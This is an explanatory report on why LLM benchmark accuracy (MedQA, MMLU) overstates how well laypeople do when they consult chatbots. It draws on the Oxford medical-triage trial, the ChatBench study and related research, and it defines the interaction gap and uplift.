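# Why benchmark accuracy fails to predict outcomes when laypeople use AI

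## What does benchmark accuracy leave out?

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. Developers and researchers usually judge an LLM by a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which the model answers with no user involved. Models score highly on benchmarks of medical, legal and general knowledge, but we can't safely infer that people who consult them will get good answers, especially laypeople, who have no professional training in the field they are asking about. Researchers at the University of Oxford ran the best-known trial, using models from 2024. The models named a relevant medical condition in about 95% of cases when they received the case directly, but members of the public who consulted them did so in about a third of cases at most.

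Many people are in the same position as those participants. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. The figure was 230 million in January 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June for *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, and 34% said they used chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Smaller but substantial numbers use them for legal and financial questions. In the UK survey behind JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, about one in six people with a recent legal dispute had asked a chatbot about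 it. Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that 18% of US adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had turned to AI tools for some of it.

### How MedQA and MMLU work

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) presents MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions compiled from board examinations and mock tests in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions, each with four options and one correct answer. Some test knowledge of a single fact. Others describe a patient at length, and the test-taker must choose the most probable diagnosis, the best treatment or the examination to do next.

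One of their sample questions concerns a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. The question includes his sexual history, including unprotected sex on a recent trip, his diabetes, his mother's rheumatoid arthritis, his temperature, blood pressure and pulse, the findings of a physical examination, and the results of three laboratory tests on his urine. It then lists four possible causes, of which the correct one is the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis*. The question is not easy, because the model has to recognize that the white cells in the urine matter and the mother's arthritis does not. But much of the diagnostic work was done before the model received the question. The man mentioned the trip only because somebody asked about recent travel, somebody examined him, and a laboratory ran the tests. A man at home with a phone knows he is in pain and may be worried about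 the trip, but he has no urine culture to report.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a much broader benchmark with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Students collected the questions from free online sources. The prompt (the text that the model receives) names the subject, gives up to five solved examples, and then presents the new question with its four options, followed by "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text. The evaluator takes the most probable letter as the model's answer and compares it with the key, so a model could get every question right without writing a sentence of advice. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and blind guessing would yield 25%.

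The answer options can help the model a lot. In one of the law questions, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign warning off trespassers and is injured by an explosive charge buried in the householder's driveway. The model must decide whether he can recover damages. Each option gives a yes or no with a reason or condition, such as that the salesman had ignored the warning or that the householder reasonably feared intruders. The model therefore has to judge between considerations that the question's author has already picked out, whereas a real claimant would first have to find out what they were.

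Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the knowledge a model had acquired in training, and they used multiple-choice questions because free text is hard to grade and has no standard metric. Leaving users out of the test suits that purpose, because every model gets the same wording and anyone can easily repeat the measurement. The problem arises only when someone uses the score to predict what people will achieve with the model.

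Scores rose quickly. OpenAI's strongest GPT-3 model got 43.9% of MMLU right in 2020. By 2024, the company's GPT-4o averaged 84% on HELM, a public leaderboard, according to *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025). Hendrycks and colleagues also reported 34.5% for crowd workers without special training and an estimated 89.8% for experts. GPT-4o's score is close to the expert estimate, but the people and the models were tested separately, so the comparison doesn't show how well a layperson would do with a model's help.

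Both benchmarks are still used. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) calls MMLU a standard benchmark and analyses 4,272 models' answers to it, while *MedMASLab* (2026) uses the US part of MedQA to test systems in which several medical models work together. Some newer tests are closer to real use. OpenAI works with physicians who write realistic health scenarios and detailed rubrics for a strong response, so a model earns credit for communicating clearly or for sending someone to urgent care when the case requires it. This is a real improvement on multiple-choice questions, but it still tests the response, and a person can read an excellent response and still make the wrong decision.

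### What a user has to do instead

Suppose a woman has a sore, slightly swollen calf two days after a long flight. Before any model can help her, she has to recognize that she has a problem. She went running yesterday, so she could easily attribute the ache to the run.

If she does open a chatbot, she has to choose which facts to report. The flight and her contraceptive pill both make a blood clot more likely, but if she doesn't know this, she has no particular reason to mention either. She also has to phrase a question. With the same symptoms, she could ask "Why is one of my calves swollen?" or "How do I treat a pulled calf muscle?", and the second question already assumes a diagnosis.

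When the reply arrives, she has to read all of it, including what comes after the paragraph that confirms what she already thought. It may list both a muscle strain and a clot, with different advice for each, so she has to choose among the suggestions. Finally, she has to act, either by going to hospital this evening or by putting her leg up and seeing how it feels on Monday.

A benchmark version of the same case would give her age, the flight, the pill and the swelling, then offer four options. The benchmark in effect replaces the first three steps (noticing, selecting, phrasing) with an expert's written summary, and the last three (reading, choosing, acting) with a comparison to an answer key. Chang and colleagues draw a similar contrast, though only about wording. A benchmark prompt contains the entire question, whereas users who want the same thing phrase it differently, leave information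 out of their early messages, or rely on what they said before.

The final step matters because people do take it. In Gallup results from April 2026, 14% of those who had recently used AI for health information said the information had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days. Gallup estimates that this represents about 14 million US adults. A survey of this kind cannot show how many of them needed the visit.

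Users can improve outcomes as well as worsen them. A woman who knows her own body may reject a bad suggestion, and a conversation, unlike an exam question, lets the model fix mistakes or fill gaps by asking, for example, whether she has travelled lately. Researchers therefore need to measure how much user involvement changes the outcome, and in which direction, rather than assume a loss.

### The interaction gap and uplift

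The measurement needs three numbers. *Model-alone accuracy* is the share of tasks that a model gets right when it receives the full task directly. *Unassisted accuracy* is the share that people get right without the model. *Assisted accuracy* is the share that people get right when they use the model and give the final answer themselves. Two subtractions then give the quantities of interest:

Interaction gap = model-alone accuracy − assisted accuracy

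Uplift = assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy

A hypothetical example shows why both the interaction gap and the uplift are needed. Suppose a model alone gets 90% of a set of cases right, people using it get 60% right, and similar people without it get 50% right. The interaction gap is 30 percentage points and the uplift is 10. Someone might call the model a failure with the public based on the gap alone, or a success based on the uplift alone. A developer trying to improve the product needs to know the gap, because it measures how much of the model's ability users did not turn into right answers. The uplift matters more to a health service deciding whether to offer the model, because it measures what people gained from having it.

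Uplift and the gap add up to the model's lead over unaided people, which here is 40 points, with 10 points of uplift and a gap of 30. But either can change while the other stays the same. If a new version of the model scored 96% while its users stayed at 60%, the gap would grow to 36 points and uplift would not change. If the people without the model used a good website and also got 60% right, uplift would fall to zero and the gap would still be 30. Uplift can even be negative, if the model leads people away from answers they would have got right, and so can the gap, if people catch enough of the model's mistakes to beat its score.

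A 30-point gap can build up from steps that each look fairly reliable. Suppose a person using the same hypothetical model, which is 90% accurate, has to select the facts, phrase the question, read the reply and choose among its suggestions. If each of these four steps spoils one in ten of the answers that would otherwise have been right, the final accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 59%. This calculation simplifies real conversations, where errors at one step affect the likelihood of errors at the next and people also have knowledge of their own.

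Comparing these numbers means little unless they come from the same tasks. A 90% on licensing questions can't be compared with a 60% on everyday symptoms, because the difference might come entirely from the questions. Chang and colleagues therefore turned a benchmark into conversations. They collected all three kinds of answer to 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, using two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants answered some questions on their own and others after chatting with an unnamed chatbot, and earned ten cents for each right answer. They started from ready-made exam questions, so the study didn't test whether people notice a problem in the first place, but they were otherwise free to conduct the conversation as they liked.

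Model-alone accuracy depends on how it is measured. Chang and colleagues used more than one method. In one, the model could reply only with a letter, as on many leaderboards. In another, it received the question and options with no further instructions and responded in free text, and GPT-4o then extracted the answer. The second method is closer to what a chatbot user sees, and the two can produce quite different scores for the same model. An interaction gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluators questioned the model.

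Unassisted accuracy needs the same care, because it may measure either what people know by themselves or what they manage with their usual sources, such as a search engine or a health website. A model's uplift will tend to be larger against the first baseline than the second. For someone who would otherwise have searched the web, only the second comparison matters much in practice.

Comparing people who already use chatbots with people who don't isn't a reliable way to tell whether chatbots help, because the two groups differ to begin with. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of US college graduates used chatbots for health, against 23% of adults with no more than a high school education. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning participants to groups at random, so that the groups are alike on average before the test begins. One group uses the model, and the control group does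 the same tasks without it. If the first group does better by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely reason. A study with no control group can still measure the interaction gap, since that requires only the model and its users, but it can't show whether those users would have done just as well without the model.

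## What happened when the public used chatbots to assess symptoms?

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes the Oxford trial, in which 1,298 UK adults each read one or two invented medical cases, decided what kind of care the patient needed, and named the conditions they suspected. Three groups consulted a chatbot, while a control group used whatever its members would normally use at home. The paper appeared in February 2026, but the researchers collected the answers between August and October 2024, using models from that year.

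### The cases, the questions and the groups

Each case was a vignette, a written description that participants had to treat as their own situation. Three doctors wrote ten vignettes about common conditions and revised each one until they all agreed on the right disposition, meaning the level of care to choose. The five options were looking after yourself at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department, and an ambulance. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

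In the haemorrhage case, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache while at the cinema with friends. The vignette also describes his degree course, habits and medical history, most of which has nothing to do with the headache. The doctors included irrelevant details in every vignette so that participants had to work out what mattered, as they would with their own symptoms.

Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case. The researchers pooled these lists and counted a participant's answer as correct if it included at least one condition on the pooled list, allowing for misspellings. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average. A disposition was correct only if it matched the one the first three doctors had agreed on.

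Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups, keeping each similar to the UK adult population. GPT-4o was used by 340 people, Llama 3 by 343 and Command R+ by 314, and the control group had 301. The researchers picked OpenAI's GPT-4o because the public was most likely to be using it, and Meta's Llama 3 because anyone can download it and build a medical product on it. Command R+, from Cohere, searches the internet before it replies. Participants did not know which model they had, and they had to send it at least one message per case, with no upper limit. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Unassisted accuracy in this trial is therefore people's accuracy with their usual sources. Each group produced 600 answers, at most two per person.

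To measure how accurate each model was on its own, the researchers gave it the full text of the vignettes and the questions that participants had to answer, and collected 600 responses per model. They had registered their plan for the human trial in advance but added this test later to help them understand the human results.

### What participants got right

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. They chose the right disposition much less often, in 56.3% of cases on average (64.7% for GPT-4o, 55.5% for Command R+ and 48.8% for Llama 3). Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

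People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The average interaction gap was therefore at least 60 percentage points for conditions and at least 12 for dispositions. For Llama 3, chance could explain the gap in dispositions.

The control group was better at naming conditions than any of the chatbot groups. Its odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean the control group was right 1.76 times as often. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the control group's accuracy was 47%, or odds of 0.47 / 0.53 = 0.89. Dividing by 1.76 gives odds of about 0.50 for the chatbot users, or an accuracy of about 34%. Having a chatbot thus lowered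 accuracy by roughly 13 points. The control group was also better at naming the more serious conditions, which the doctors had listed separately as red flags.

For dispositions, none of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group. Across all four groups, 43% of answers were right. With 600 answers per group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of a few points. But GPT-4o alone scored about 20 points higher than people did without it, and people who used it did hardly any better than those who didn't.

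Participants in every group tended to choose less urgent care than the case needed, an error called under-triage. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 leaned slightly towards more urgent care than the control group, but Bean and colleagues did not find the difference significant.

GPT-4o's users did no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care and worse at identifying conditions, but they were more willing to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes. A developer who relied on user satisfaction would have wrongly concluded that the model had helped.

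In a short summary for general readers, Bean and colleagues write that people "are better off not using chatbots". The evidence supports that for naming conditions with these three models, but it supports only the weaker claim that the chatbots didn't noticeably help people choose a level of care, which determines whether they reach a doctor in time.

Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher on the trial, told Science News for *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that the models had the medical knowledge and the problem was their interaction with people. This explanation fits the results for identifying conditions better than those for choosing dispositions. Someone who always copied GPT-4o's disposition would have been wrong in more than a third of cases, or in about half if they copied Llama 3's. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, suggests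 a possible reason for these errors in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. She says models may learn mainly from textbooks and case reports, with far less exposure to the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make through experience.

### Where the right conditions went missing

The researchers also checked whether the models mentioned relevant conditions during the conversations. They used GPT-4o to extract every condition a model mentioned, and compared these with the doctors' lists. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when working alone, but mentioned one in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, a drop of 29 percentage points. Users' final accuracy was at most 34.5%, so at least another 31 points were lost between the conversation and the final answer.

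A participant could arrive at a relevant condition in two ways. Either the model mentioned one and the participant included it in the final answer, which is uptake, or the model never mentioned one and the participant found it anyway. Final accuracy is the sum of the two:

Final accuracy = P(mentioned) × P(adopted | mentioned) + P(not mentioned) × P(found anyway | not mentioned)

The vertical bar means "given that". For GPT-4o, the chance of a mention was 0.657 and the chance of no mention was 0.343. If nobody found a relevant condition without the model's help, uptake would be at its maximum of 0.345 / 0.657, or about 53%. If 20% of the people who got no useful mention had found a relevant condition by themselves, they would have contributed about 7 percentage points to the final accuracy, and uptake could have been no more than 42%. Even these figures overstate the model's influence, since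 they count a condition as adopted even if the participant had thought of it before the model mentioned it.

The same calculation gives similar limits for the other two models.

| Model (2024) | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Users' final answers | Highest possible uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | at most 34.5% | 53% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | at most 34.5% | 51% |
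| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | at most 34.5% | 47% |

Command R+ performed worst of the three models when tested alone, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with users. The confidence intervals overlap, so this reversal may be due to chance. The more frequent mentions did not obviously help its users, who on average listed the fewest relevant conditions of any group.

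One reason for the low uptake is that the models mixed correct suggestions with wrong ones. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on those lists, so participants' own judgement added very little compared with picking at random from the models' suggestions.

*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a conversation from the trial in which a participant played a 26-year-old new mother. She reported exhaustion and breathlessness, and the model suggested angina or a heart attack. She added that she had almost fainted and that a friend thought she looked pale, then asked for all the possible causes. The model listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar. Anaemia fits the pallor, exhaustion and breathlessness,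 but the reply did not mark it as more likely than the other three.

It is harder to say whether the user or the model caused the 29-point drop for GPT-4o that occurred before any relevant condition came up. The user may have left out a decisive symptom, the model may have failed to ask about it, or the model may have had all the information it needed but focused on something else. The researchers read some of the conversations in full and found examples of each.

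### What the conversations looked like

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one chosen at random for each combination of model and vignette. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never said where the pain was or how often it came. According to The Star, the model suggested indigestion.

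The same newspaper report attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. The figure presumably comes from these 16 transcripts, but the researchers were counting incomplete opening messages, not mistakes. Starting with incomplete information is also normal. Patients rarely tell a doctor everything in their first sentence, and the doctor doesn't diagnose them from that sentence alone. Because the sample was only 30 conversations, the share of incomplete openings among all 1,800 chatbot conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

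The models also made errors. Twice, a model gave a correct suggestion first, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. Twice, a model expanded only on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one conversation, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency line, though all the participants lived in the UK.

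Several participants mostly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. Two talked about the model rather like a person when explaining their decisions, and one of them said it had seemed confident. Another apparently held back some information to check the model's suggestions against it. Some users got conversations back on track after they had gone wrong. In one about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

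In the best-known pair of transcripts, both about the subarachnoid haemorrhage, two participants described a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one of them that this might be a migraine or tension headache and suggested a dark, quiet room, fluids and an over-the-counter painkiller, which could have been fatal advice for a real patient. It told the other to go to an emergency department or call an ambulance, because the symptoms could mean meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

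In the published transcripts, only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of a haemorrhage. That participant also called it the worst headache ever and asked what to do, while the first only described the symptoms. So GPT-4o did not give opposite advice on the same facts. Bean and colleagues call the two messages very similar, and they do look similar to a layperson, but the differences matter medically. A chatbot can also reply differently to two identical messages, so a single pair of conversations can't show how much of the difference in advice came from the wording.

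This doesn't excuse GPT-4o's answer, though. In *Medical chatbots*, the biostatistician Lumley (2026) points out that the stiff neck both participants mentioned was itself a sign of something very serious. Lumley also argues that learning what to ask a non-specialist is an important part of a doctor's training. The first participant had no way of knowing that the speed of onset mattered, but one question from GPT-4o would have brought out that detail.

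Such questions were rare. Amelung and colleagues took twelve of the longest conversations from the trial, covering two of the vignettes, and had two experts rate them using a method designed to assess medical school applicants. The models were almost always polite. They did worst at "structuring", which includes getting the essential information from the patient and conveying information in a form that suits them. The experts rarely saw a model ask a targeted question at the right moment. In one conversation, a participant with severe abdominal pain asked twice about the disposition, whether they needed to be seen that day, and both times the model replied that it could find no information on the matter. We can't tell from twelve unusually long conversations how common such failures were.

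### Exam questions on the same conditions

Bean and colleagues also compared the trial's results with scores on MedQA, the benchmark of medical licensing questions. They selected the 236 MedQA questions that involved conditions relevant to their ten vignettes and gave them to the same three models, with the usual five solved examples. For each of the 30 combinations of model and vignette, they compared the model's score on the relevant questions with the accuracy of the people who had used that model on that vignette.

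The benchmark score exceeded users' accuracy in all 30 pairs for conditions and in 26 of 30 for dispositions. The models mostly scored above 60% on the exam questions, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. In several pairs, a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

The researchers matched benchmark questions to the human results by condition, which was fairer than comparing a general medical score with results on a handful of everyday complaints. But they found only six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, against 40 each on pneumonia and anaemia. With six questions, one more right answer raises the score by 17 percentage points, so the individual comparisons are unreliable. Random error of this kind would not make the benchmark score higher in 56 of 60 comparisons, however. The researchers also tried simulated patients, whose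 results were closer to the human results on average but did not predict them well either.

### Weaknesses of the trial

The scoring rule for conditions probably made the interaction gap look larger than it was. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one relevant condition, and wrong ones carried no penalty, so longer lists had an advantage. If each condition on a list had an independent 34% chance of being right, the rate for the models' suggestions in conversation, a person who named one condition would be right 34% of the time. A model that named five would include at least one right answer about 87% of the time (1 − 0.66⁵), even though each suggestion was no more likely to be right. Bean and colleagues report how many conditions the models mentioned in conversation and how many people listed, but their main paper doesn't report how many the models listed when working alone.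 We therefore can't tell how much of the 60-point gap is due to the length of the lists.

The rule also affects the estimate of uptake. A participant who copied down everything the model suggested would have scored as well as the model, while one who sensibly wrote down only the most likely suggestions risked losing the point. The researchers didn't penalize wrong answers because they had asked for "all" the conditions relevant to the decision, but an average of 1.33 conditions suggests that most people gave their best guess.

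Dispositions don't have this problem, because everyone chose one of five options. The average gap for dispositions was at least 12 points, and GPT-4o's was at least 20. These gaps are serious but much smaller than those for conditions. The comparison with the control group is also more reliable, because it compares people with other people who answered the same questions and were scored the same way.

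Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, raised a different objection to the model-alone figures, telling heise online that the comparison was "somewhat misleading" because people with expertise had probably formulated the models' queries. The models in fact received the same vignettes and questions as the participants, but doctors had written the vignettes, so each model got a complete and orderly account that a patient would hardly ever provide. The 94.9% is best read as what the models could do with ideal information, rather than what a competent user could have got out of them.

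The researchers used invented vignettes to avoid putting anyone at risk, and they acknowledge as a limitation that these leave out the urgency and stress of real symptoms. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford, similarly said in the New York Times article that The Star reprinted that people may talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. It isn't obvious which way the vignettes bias the results. Participants had all the important facts on the screen, including some that a real patient might never have noticed. But a real patient can press on the sore spot and report what happens, whereas a participant who gets a question that the vignette doesn't cover can only guess.

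Each participant received £2.25, with no bonus for right answers. Some may have hurried, which a model does not do, so low effort could have widened the interaction gap. Low effort explains the difference between the groups less well, since the control group received the same fee and did better. To account for that difference, low effort would have to hurt people using a chatbot more than people searching the web. That is possible, because a search for "sudden headache stiff neck" returns a page that somebody has already organized, while a chatbot's reply depends on what the user bothers to type.

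Each group gave six hundred answers, but these covered only ten cases. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair for those cases, but it doesn't show that the same result would hold for other illnesses. Bean and colleagues note that they chose common conditions whose symptoms people may recognize, and that results might differ for rarer conditions or less typical symptoms. A health service website probably works best for common conditions, so the control group may have found these cases easier than rarer ones.

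Participants also used the models through a research platform instead of the companies' own apps, and the connection sometimes failed. The researchers replaced 98 people whose model had not responded at all, and Amelung and colleagues reproduce at least one conversation that contains an empty reply. Similar numbers of people in each group dropped out after reaching the cases, so there is no sign that frustrated chatbot users left and distorted the comparison.

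The age of the models matters most to anyone applying the result today. Mahdi told Science News that they were state of the art in late 2024, but OpenAI has since phased out the version of GPT-4o that the researchers tested. A company spokesperson told The New York Times, in the article that The Star reprinted, that the models then behind ChatGPT were significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more often would address one of the failures in the transcripts, but users might still answer poorly or pick the wrong suggestion at the end. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, since newer or specialized models are likely to score higher on medical benchmarks. But they also say it is unclear whether people would do any better with such models. Unless people do at least as well, the results are a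 lower bound only on how the models perform alone.

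## How well does model accuracy predict accuracy with users?

The Oxford researchers matched exam questions to their cases only by condition, so some of the difference between benchmark scores and users' results may have come from the questions. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same 396 MMLU questions to measure the accuracy of models alone, people alone, and people using the models. Their published dataset, ChatBench, includes 7,336 conversations with the 2024 models GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b.

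Saying that a benchmark "predicts" how people will do with a model could mean that its score is close to the accuracy users reach, that it puts models in the right order with realistic distances between them, or that it shows which questions users will get right. A benchmark can do one of these and fail at another.

### Answering first or going straight to the chatbot

The questions covered mathematics at three levels (228 questions), conceptual physics (84) and moral reasoning (84). The main study had 650 participants, recruited online in the United States. Each answered three questions alone and then nine more with a chatbot.

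Half of the participants, the answer-first group, had to attempt each of the nine questions alone before they could use the chatbot. The direct-to-AI group could use it immediately. The answer-first condition shows whether a person's answer got better or worse after the conversation. But someone who has already worked on a problem may use a chatbot differently, and most people outside a study probably don't attempt the question first, so the researchers included both conditions. Average accuracy was similar in the two.

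Participants had to send at least one message per question. The researchers disabled copy-and-paste because people with a real question usually have to put it into words themselves. They also had each model answer every question 50 times in each test format, so the model-alone scores have very little random error.

### How close the scores were

Models' accuracy on the usual letter-only test poorly predicted the accuracy of users assisted by them. The two differed by an average of 21 percentage points in either direction (the mean absolute deviation) across ten combinations of model and subject. When the models could reply in free text, the average difference fell to 10 points. The table shows the results for people who went straight to the chatbot.

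| Model (2024) and subject | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary mathematics | 74% | 99% | 78% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, high school mathematics | 49% | 85% | 41% | 70% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 44% | 73% | 28% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, conceptual physics | 96% | 97% | 55% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, moral reasoning | 80% | 72% | 73% | 79% |
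| Llama-3.1-8b, elementary mathematics | 43% | 88% | 81% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8b, high school mathematics | 30% | 64% | 45% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8b, college mathematics | 30% | 41% | 40% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8b, conceptual physics | 57% | 62% | 46% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8b, moral reasoning | 31% | 49% | 79% | 72% |

Most of the letter-only scores are too low. GPT-4o's score on high school mathematics rose from 49% to 85% when it could write freely, probably because it could work through the problem before choosing. In conceptual physics, which needs less calculation, the format made almost no difference to its score.

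Whether GPT-4o had an interaction gap depends on the test format. Averaged over the five subjects, its users scored about 7 points higher than the model alone did when it answered with only a letter, and about 10 points lower than it did when it answered in free text. The free-text comparison is fairer, because the chatbot could also write out its working for users. Many newer models reason before they reply even when asked for only a letter, so letter-only tests probably underestimate their accuracy by less.

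Two later analyses of the same data seem to contradict each other for this reason. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, while *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GPT-4o alone outperformed people who used it. Riedl and Weidmann's model-alone scores, 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama, are the letter-only test results over all 396 questions. In free text, GPT-4o got about 87% of the questions right and its users about 78%, so the advantage Riedl and Weidmann report for people with GPT-4o disappears.

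The gap between a model's free-text score and its users' accuracy varies too much to correct by subtracting a fixed number of points. In mathematics and physics, GPT-4o's users scored between 7 and 21 points below the model. Llama's users scored within 5 points of their model in the same subjects, but beat it by 23 points on moral reasoning. Even there, having Llama did not help them, since people alone got 79% right and people with Llama got 72%, a difference that chance could explain.

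In most subjects, though, people did better with the chatbot than alone, unlike the participants in the Oxford trial. GPT-4o raised accuracy by 29 points in both high school mathematics and physics. The difference between the studies may be partly because people who worked alone in this one had only their own knowledge, whereas the Oxford control group could search the web.

Scores can also change before any user is involved. Developers usually run benchmarks through an API, which lets their software send prompts directly to a model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through the APIs and the chat products of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. Accuracy was 3.4 points lower in the chat products on average. The companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers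 in a chat product, so some of the difference may come from mismatched versions. But an organization that buys a chat product based on API scores can't tell whether the versions match either.

### The order and spacing of models

GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points in free text, by 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and by 5 points among those who answered first. The benchmark predicted the order correctly but greatly overstated how much the choice of model mattered to users.

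The accuracy gap between the models is bound to shrink somewhat with users, because the choice of model makes no difference when people rely on their own knowledge. The gap also shrank because users lost many of GPT-4o's right answers and caught some of Llama's wrong ones. Chang and colleagues point out that a small model running on the user's own device might be preferable to a much larger one if users do almost as well with it.

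The study is a weak test of whether benchmarks rank models correctly, because it compared only two models and one was clearly stronger. Even an unreliable benchmark would probably have put them in the right order. Buyers more often choose between models with similar scores, where a small difference in how well people can work with each could reverse the order. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) provides limited evidence of this. Models of nearly equal general capability differed by up to 11 points in teamwork, though their teammates were scripts and other models, not people.

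In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages. Participants had the manual and a chatbot that retrieved passages from it. The chatbot ran on a Llama model with 3, 8 or 70 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. At every size, people with the chatbot did better than the chatbot did alone when given each question once. People with the 8-billion and 70-billion models did about equally well, and both groups did better than those with the smallest model.

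This agrees with the shrinking lead in ChatBench, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Each group had fewer than 40 people, too few to rule out a modest advantage for the largest model. Participants also used the manual for about a third of their answers, so the chatbot was not their only source. Because nobody worked without the chatbot, Froma and colleagues could not measure uplift.

### Which questions users get right

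Average scores can agree even when the model and its users succeed on different questions, so Chang and colleagues compared the model's free-text accuracy on its own with users' assisted accuracy on each question. The correlation, which measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.45 for people who went straight to the chatbot and 0.46 for those who answered before using it. Squaring these values gives about 0.2, so differences in the model's accuracy accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation between questions in users' accuracy.

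Each question had only a limited number of human answers, which alone would keep the correlation below 1. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated users who had exactly the model's chance of getting each question right, drawing as many answers per question as they had real ones. Across 100 simulations, the correlations ranged from 0.88 to 0.94, so the limited number of answers can't explain the observed correlation.

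Model-alone accuracy correlated even more weakly with uplift, or how much a model helps, at 0.26 and 0.27 in the two conditions. Uplift is a difference between two imprecise estimates, which makes it noisier than either. The researchers calculated a ceiling for the other correlation but not for this one, so it is harder to say how much of the weakness is real.

Taking into account how accurately people answered each question without AI improved predictions of users' accuracy with it, but not enough to make them reliable. A formula that combined this measure with the model's accuracy alone produced predictions that had a correlation of 0.63 with users' accuracy in the direct-to-AI condition and 0.55 in the answer-first condition. A simulated user trained on the conversations achieved similar correlations on new questions.

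A person's ability without a model was also an imperfect predictor of their ability with one. Riedl and Weidmann estimated both for each participant, adjusting for question difficulty, and found a correlation of 0.34. The correlation was 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone instead of three, which gives a more precise measure of ability.

### How the conversations differed from the benchmark

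Chang and colleagues counted a conversation as resembling the benchmark if the user began with a near-exact version of the question, the model gave an answer, and the user submitted that answer. They classified the conversations with GPT-4o, which labeled only 34% as meeting all three conditions.

The ban on copying and pasting probably lowered this share. Froma and colleagues examined their participants' messages and found that pasting in the question was the most common strategy. People tried other strategies, such as splitting up the question or adding context, mainly when pasting didn't work.

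Users sometimes got a question wrong even though the model, working alone, had answered it correctly all 50 times. This happened in more than 300 conversations with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama. In most of these conversations, the model did not give the user the correct answer, so users ignoring good advice cannot explain most of the errors. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 36% of them, no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. Llama gave the correct answer in 23%, no clear answer in 34% and a wrong one in 43%.

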